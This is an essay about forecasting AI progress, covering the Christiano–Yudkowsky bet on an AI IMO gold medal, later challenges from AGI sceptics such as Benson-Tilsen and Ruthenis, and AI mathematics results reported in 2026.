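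Christiano also gave a one in three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. He gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a two in three chance of having reached a lot of cities if Tesla succeeded, and a 10 percent chance of operating in about half of the big American cities if it didn't. At the end of 2024 Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo was open to the public in only a few cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Christiano had in effect given roughly this outcome a 60 percent chance (two thirds times 90 percent). Yudkowsky gave no probabilities of his own, so Christiano's success doesn't favour either view.

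### How the IMO bet came about

The bet began when Christiano mentioned theorem proving as a possible early indicator of AI's abilities. Yudkowsky responded with a version of his old question, asking whether there was anything it "shouldn't be able to do in the next 5 years". Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that can win a gold medal, which he thought was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI managed it in 2024. Christiano gave that a probability of about 1 percent, later 2 percent, and less than 4 percent by the end of 2025. When a commenter pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about 8 percent by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled their figure and said "at least 16%".

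Yudkowsky then asked how far ahead Christiano could reliably see that something would not happen. He called this ability "Nope Vision" and thought it extended about two years, except in very clear cases. He cited the 2017 panel, where the Winograd answer had held for two years but not three. Christiano replied that the range depends on how long and robust the available trend is, and that theorem proving offered little to extrapolate from.

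Christiano next looked through ten past IMOs and imagined how a very good theorem prover would do. Gold was easier than he remembered, because in some years four correct solutions out of six were enough. He judged that a machine was unlikely to win gold in four of the ten years, had a difficult but possible task in another four, and could plausibly win in the remaining two. He raised his estimate for gold to 8 percent and moved the 4 percent to a harder condition. In early 2022 he posted the final terms:

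- **Gold medal:** in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's IMO is able to win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano gave this less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent.
- **Hardest problem:** under the same conditions, an AI is able to solve the hardest problem. This is normally problem 6, but problem 3 takes its place if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. Christiano gave this less than 4 percent, and Yudkowsky gave no figure.

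Yudkowsky's original wording was slightly looser, since he only required that the ability exist by the end of 2025. Both men bet credibility instead of money and dropped the Grand Challenge's rule that the developer must release the AI publicly.

### The result

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. Three former medallists, whom OpenAI had asked to grade the proofs, gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that the contest's graders had given the same score to a version of its Gemini model. Both models kept to the contestants' time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

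Christiano was right about the hardest problem, since neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 and finished one point short of gold. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, and the systems failed to solve it. They also took up to three days on some solutions.

Christiano's first answer to the original challenge was, in effect, an IMO gold medal, at 96 percent confidence, and it would have been wrong. After looking at old exam papers for a while, he changed his answer to the hardest IMO problem, at the same confidence, and was right. But AI won gold three years and eight months after he had said it was more than five years away, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about forecasting more than two years ahead.

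### How much the bet was worth

Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16 percent chance of winning the gold medal and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so the win favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1. Someone who had found them equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by 67 percent to 33 percent on this evidence alone. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1, and he would have needed seven or eight such results to offset one gold medal. If he had kept his earlier estimate of 4 percent, the ratio against him after the win would have been 4 to 1.

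Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, giving it a 16 percent chance. A Manifold market on the same question stood at 58 percent in early 2022, until one trader bet it down to 40. The market behaved oddly at first, but even 40 percent is 2.5 times Yudkowsky's estimate, which is larger than the ratio of his estimate to Christiano's. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky, though probably for different reasons, believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 percent.

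The medal is even weaker evidence that progress comes in jumps. OpenAI's theorem prover had solved two IMO problems by early 2022. By 2024 AI systems could solve 27 of 30 past geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for the average human gold medallist. A silver medal followed that July. Someone who expected smooth but fast progress could have predicted gold in 2025. Christiano misjudged the speed, but these earlier results look much like the smooth progress he expects of AI in general.

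### The bets they did not make

Christiano and colleagues came closer to the real disagreement when they discussed how much a single clever idea can achieve. Their example was the transformer, the neural network design behind the GPT models. Christiano interpreted its first results as matching earlier translation systems with 10 to 100 times less computing, which surprised him. Yudkowsky expected more gains that large, but Christiano did not, and thought that within a few years even an idea that helped as much as a fourfold increase in computing would be very surprising. This disagreement could have made a good bet, but Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the necessary figures for expensive models, and the two never settled the terms.

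Christiano also gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky thought the proof would probably come first but was reluctant to go as high as 80 percent, partly because growth might speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, without any such growth. Even if Yudkowsky had said 80 percent, the result would favour him by a likelihood ratio of only 2.4 to 1. Before the proof, he had also warned that the problem might happen to suit existing methods, and Christiano had said on reflection that a proof would not be that surprising.

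### Whether Yudkowsky's view is testable

A critic on LessWrong later wrote that Christiano's efforts to get Yudkowsky to bet "went nowhere, or barely anywhere", and called the IMO bet weak and unrelated to the dispute. The critic thought Yudkowsky either makes no near-term predictions that differ from the obvious ones, or only predicts how predictable things are, which is hard to bet on.

Another user defended Yudkowsky by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. People could predict from physics that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Christiano claims to know something about the path as well, so the defender thought Christiano should list what he expects and let Yudkowsky bet against the list as a whole. The critic objected that Christiano would then be taking all the risk, while Yudkowsky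 judged him against a standard that existed only in Yudkowsky's head.

Betting against a list can be fair only if Yudkowsky says how many surprises he expects, though he would not have to say which ones. Christiano gave an example with eight unlikely events, where he gives each a 4 percent chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12 percent. If none of them happens, the result favours Christiano by 2 to 1, and if exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by about 1.6 to 1.

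Cotra had proposed something similar, a bet on how many of a set of benchmarks would improve faster than their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how to define a break in a trend. He also expected most benchmark trends to continue, because researchers work to improve whatever they measure. He expected jumps mostly in abilities nobody had been measuring, which makes his view much harder to test.

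The comparison with the Moon explains why Yudkowsky's 2017 argument can't simply be turned against him. Predicting that AGI will not arrive within ten years implies something about the next two, while predicting that it will arrive suddenly at some point does not. But physicists could check their theories against other observations long before anyone launched a rocket, and Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence has no comparable record. His lack of near-term predictions doesn't count against him, but it leaves other people with little besides his arguments to judge him by.

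Someone with a view like his can still make some near-term predictions. He can give surprising feats a higher probability than other people do, as in the IMO bet, and he can say what will not happen. Yudkowsky told Ngo that it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that converse like humans and can run their own corporations but are still not much good at science. He told Christiano that simply making models like GPT-3 bigger would not produce AGI, and that at least one more big insight was necessary. These claims could answer the original challenge if he added dates and said what counts as a big insight. But his view does not give him a schedule of feats that AI will achieve. He said that it would be very difficult to find an event that he thought 75 percent likely within five years and Christiano thought only 25 percent likely.

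## Answers since 2023 from people who doubt that language models lead to AGI

Yudkowsky aimed his 2017 question at people with long timelines. Two people who doubt that language models will lead to AGI have since answered versions of it on LessWrong. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, named a feat, and people objected that it was too impressive. Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason), named three smaller feats with a deadline about nine months away.

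### Why Benson-Tilsen names something so impressive

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving within roughly 10 to 15 years and put his median date at about 2075. He thinks researchers still lack some of the ideas needed to build it. He argues that language models can combine their concepts in new ways but can't rework them to fit a new context the way people can, and that they need far more data than a person to learn new concepts.

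When people ask him for the least impressive thing AI won't do by some year, he gives answers like "make lots of original interesting math concepts". They tell him that this is the height of intellectual work. He agrees, and suspects that AI will also lack much easier abilities for decades, such as picking up a knack, noticing a surprising analogy, or finding a way to look at a situation so that it makes sense. But he can't offer these as answers, because they aren't well-defined tasks. AI can obviously have some insights and make some predictions, but he thinks it lacks the broad creativity behind the human versions. If somebody does describe a task clearly, and it comes with feedback and many examples, AI will probably learn it soon.

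He makes an exception for mathematics because a lack of creativity is visible there. Mathematicians are supposed to publish definitions that make vague ideas exact, so readers can tell when nobody has produced an interesting definition.

This fills a gap in the 2017 debate, where the reader called Sarah thought that AI lacked something important but named no modest task that depended on it. It also makes Benson-Tilsen's view hard to test. He and people with short timelines both expect AI to master most tasks that anyone can specify, so each new success is about equally probable on both views. One way to test his view without defining tasks in advance would be to pick hours at random from ordinary people's working weeks and have judges compare each person's work with an AI's attempt at the same thing, without knowing which is which.

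### What other users said against it

One commenter offered as a counterexample a property of rings that GPT-3 had invented. Rings are number systems, such as arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In the simplest case, a clock has the property if every prime that divides its size also divides how many of its numbers have a multiplicative inverse. A clock with nine numbers has the property because six of them have inverses and 3 divides 6, but a clock with three numbers lacks it because only two have inverses and 3 does not divide 2.

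The commenter who had shared the definition found it somewhat interesting. Benson-Tilsen replied that if nobody had a better example after almost three years, the definition was probably a fluke. The commenter thought newer models should produce such flukes more often, and Benson-Tilsen asked why, in that case, there wasn't a better one from the past year. The question was reasonable, though it assumes that people had been looking for examples.

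Another objection was that asking whether AI "can" or "can't" have big insights is misleading, because abilities come in degrees and even the best mathematicians don't have such insights reliably. Benson-Tilsen answered that people do this constantly from childhood and later use the same faculties on harder problems. He never said how many concepts would count as "lots".

A third user complained that "interesting" meant whatever Benson-Tilsen found interesting, and expected the standard to rise as models improved. Benson-Tilsen accepted that his answer was hard to define precisely, which was partly his point, and was content to disagree.

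A bet can depend on somebody's taste and still have a clear result. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that he judged comparable to the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he gave odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he was at least 75 percent confident. By February 2026 he expected to lose, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August that he had conceded, more than three years early. The result was clear because Litt had specified the judge, the standard, the cost and the date. Benson-Tilsen could set a similar test by counting the AI-invented definitions that unconnected mathematicians later use in their own papers.

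### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. A few days later, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were still not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would let them produce many more results. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The models had produced many more results within eight weeks, so Gowers's argument no longer works, though they may still be worse than people at some parts of mathematics.

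Benson-Tilsen's answer was about inventing concepts, which still looked like a weakness of AI models in August. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, from the same month, also says that none of the results so far had needed an extensive new theory.

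But the essay also describes an AI counterexample to a conjecture that most mathematicians had been trying to prove. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, and an expert in that subject could probably have found it, but none had a reason to look. The essay counts recognising such an unexpected connection as a form of creativity. Benson-Tilsen had included surprising connections among the easier feats that AI would not achieve, so this result is evidence against that part of his view.

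The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes closer to his actual answer. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to detect errors. This one was neither of the two familiar codes she mentioned, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof might exist with a more natural code. Aaronson also lists a faster way to multiply matrices that takes a completely different approach from the previous records.

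At least one of these concepts is therefore original, and there may well be many more among the 372 results. When Aaronson wrote, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs, so it was unclear whether the concepts were interesting. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but thought that mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. Some of the difficulty came from bad writing. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Gasarch expects people to write enlightening accounts of the proofs eventually. If mathematicians start using the new code for other problems, Benson-Tilsen's answer will be close to failing.

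The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November adds less on this point, because a proof checker establishes that the theorem is true, but people still have to work out which of the ideas are new. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models, along with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

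### The medallists' distinction

Like Benson-Tilsen, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, distinguish proofs from concepts. In September 2026, they signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights.

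Benson-Tilsen had argued that this sign might be unreliable for AI. When a person talks sensibly about an abstract mathematical object, listeners can infer that they could also recognise it in new settings and modify it. He thinks this inference fails for language models because developers optimise them for tasks that are quick, easy to score and have many examples. If he is right, a famous proof from an AI is weaker evidence of new concepts than the same proof from a person.

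The medallists, though, complained that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods, and worried that "AI-conceived ideas" would never come fully alive unless mathematicians developed them. They did not say that AI has no ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who also rushed, publishing a milestone result early because of rumours about the AI proof. So if mathematicians have adopted few AI concepts by December 2026, that is partly because they have had only two months to read the papers.

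Six days before the declaration, Terence Tao (2026), one of the medallists, proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight. This would come close to a public test of Benson-Tilsen's answer, if the organisers could agree on a judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind doubts that the standard for mathematical understanding will stay fixed. He points out that it has changed before, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

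### Whether he has moved the goalposts

Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be truly creative, because no AI has posed a question as good as Riemann's. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the same habit as a "shell game", in which people deny ever having doubted the latest feat and promise to reconsider after the next one.

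Benson-Tilsen is in a better position than Häggström's colleague because he asked for new concepts before AI proved these theorems. He can therefore fairly say that the proofs are not what he asked for.

His own comments weaken his answer, however. Before the autumn results, a LessWrong user asked whether AI's solutions to some open problems posed by Paul Erdős had changed his mind. He replied "Very little / hard to evaluate", and said that thinking of a concept mathematicians find interesting is a narrower achievement than proving something new. If mathematicians began taking lots of concepts from language models and building theories on them, he would find it "surprising / alarming / confusing". But he added that it wouldn't be mind-blowing if AI turned out to be able to produce some concepts of this kind, too, without much progress towards general intelligence.

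He may be right about that, but it lets him keep his view even if AI does what he said it wouldn't. To make the answer a real test, he would have to say in advance which concepts he would dismiss this way.

### Three answers with a deadline

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI, and that somebody would probably find a different approach in the 2030s. Ruthenis later commented that AI had not advanced towards AGI since 2022. On this view, AI would still improve steadily on small, self-contained problems and knowledge quizzes, so most benchmark results could not be evidence against it.

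A reader then asked for the easiest problem that Ruthenis was 95 percent confident AI would not solve by the end of 2025. Ruthenis said that AI would not:

- consistently suggest useful and non-obvious directions for Ruthenis's own research;
- play games like Pokémon competently without training for them;
- stop failing whole classes of trick questions, such as "what is 9.11 minus 9.9?" or "how many r's are in strawberry?"

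For the second and third answers, the ability had to come only from training on more text and from whatever carried over from reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and programming.

### Why 95 percent became 76

Ruthenis soon corrected the confidence level. The 95 percent applied only if the bear case was right, and Ruthenis gave the bear case an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the two gives 76 percent.

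The 76 percent figure is a minimum, because AI could also fail at these tasks if the bear case was wrong. Another user guessed that AI would then have an 80 percent chance of success, which would make the overall chance of success 20 percent (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80) and the chance of failure 80 percent.

People who answer the challenge rely on their view of the field and can easily forget to consider how likely that view is to be wrong. Ruthenis wasn't sure about being even 95 percent confident that humanity would survive until 2026, because some unknown start-up might build a superintelligent AI.

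The correction also shows a problem with high confidence thresholds. Even if the bear case made failure at some task certain, Ruthenis could be 95 percent confident of failure overall only if AI had at least a 75 percent chance of failing when the bear case was wrong (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95). AI's failure at such a task would therefore favour the bear case by at most 1.33 to 1.

The answers Ruthenis actually gave are much better tests. Under the other user's guess, a failure by AI favours the bear case by 4.75 to 1 and should raise Ruthenis's confidence in it from 80 to 95 percent. A success counts against the bear case by 16 to 1 and should cut that confidence from 80 to 20 percent. Someone who is only fairly sure of a view will often do better to answer at a lower threshold and say so.

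### How the three answers turned out

Only Ruthenis can grade the answer about research directions. One user objected that most humans can't do this either, and Ruthenis replied that it shouldn't be so hard for a person who had been forced to read the entire AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. Because the answer includes the word "consistently", it probably held at the end of 2025. Since then, models have become much better at research in general, but unevenly. dynomight (2026) estimates in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI makes the author about 50 percent more productive at mathematics. The AI often does hours of work in minutes but is still "pretty bad" at some of the steps.

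The answer about games also held, on the most natural reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but it took hundreds of hours and had help from software that read information from the game. Ruthenis had also described a harder version, with games released after the model's training data ended. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

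Eight months later, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports a score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. These games are much shorter than Pokémon, but a forecaster could hardly make the prediction as confidently today.

Because of the condition about training, outsiders can't tell whether the prediction itself would now have failed. Developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar games, and only they know whether they did. Ruthenis had a good reason to include the condition, though. The bear case is about how well current methods generalise, so a model that plays a game well only after practising similar ones would be consistent with it. A prediction market on a related question had looser terms, which let developers train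 on many video games as long as the AI then succeeded in a new genre. The market stood at 30 percent when Ruthenis answered.

The answer about trick questions was the safest of the three. Besides arithmetic and spelling, Ruthenis included altered versions of well-known riddles. In one, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son". The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models often repeated it even when the surgeon was explicitly the father in the altered version. When a user asked whether a model could use tools, Ruthenis replied that they wouldn't help with such riddles.

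But the class has no clear boundary. If a single failure anywhere in it is enough to keep the prediction true, then the prediction almost certainly held at the end of 2025, and nobody could ever show that it was false. Like many answers about GPT-4, it needed a pass mark, such as 95 percent correct on 200 riddles written after the model's release.

### Giving everyone the same questions

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, set up a more systematic forecasting exercise in November 2024. Carlini explains in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that people forget what they thought impossible a few years ago, and that many people with confident opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident, and wrong, five years earlier. Written forecasts give them a record to check their memories against.

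A fixed set of questions has other advantages over the challenge. Forecasters can't search for a task whose difficulty they happen to overestimate, and nobody has to decide what is impressive. With enough questions, the organisers can also measure each person's calibration. But they can ask only about things they can define, so the easier feats Benson-Tilsen has in mind would never appear on the list.

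The website AI Digest ran a survey of this kind about progress in 2025 and another about 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey helps track a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress surges. The survey is therefore a better test of people who expect such a surge than of Ruthenis, whose view allows for steady gains on benchmarks.

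*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. In March 2025, the same month as *A Bear Case*, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, but his figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low.
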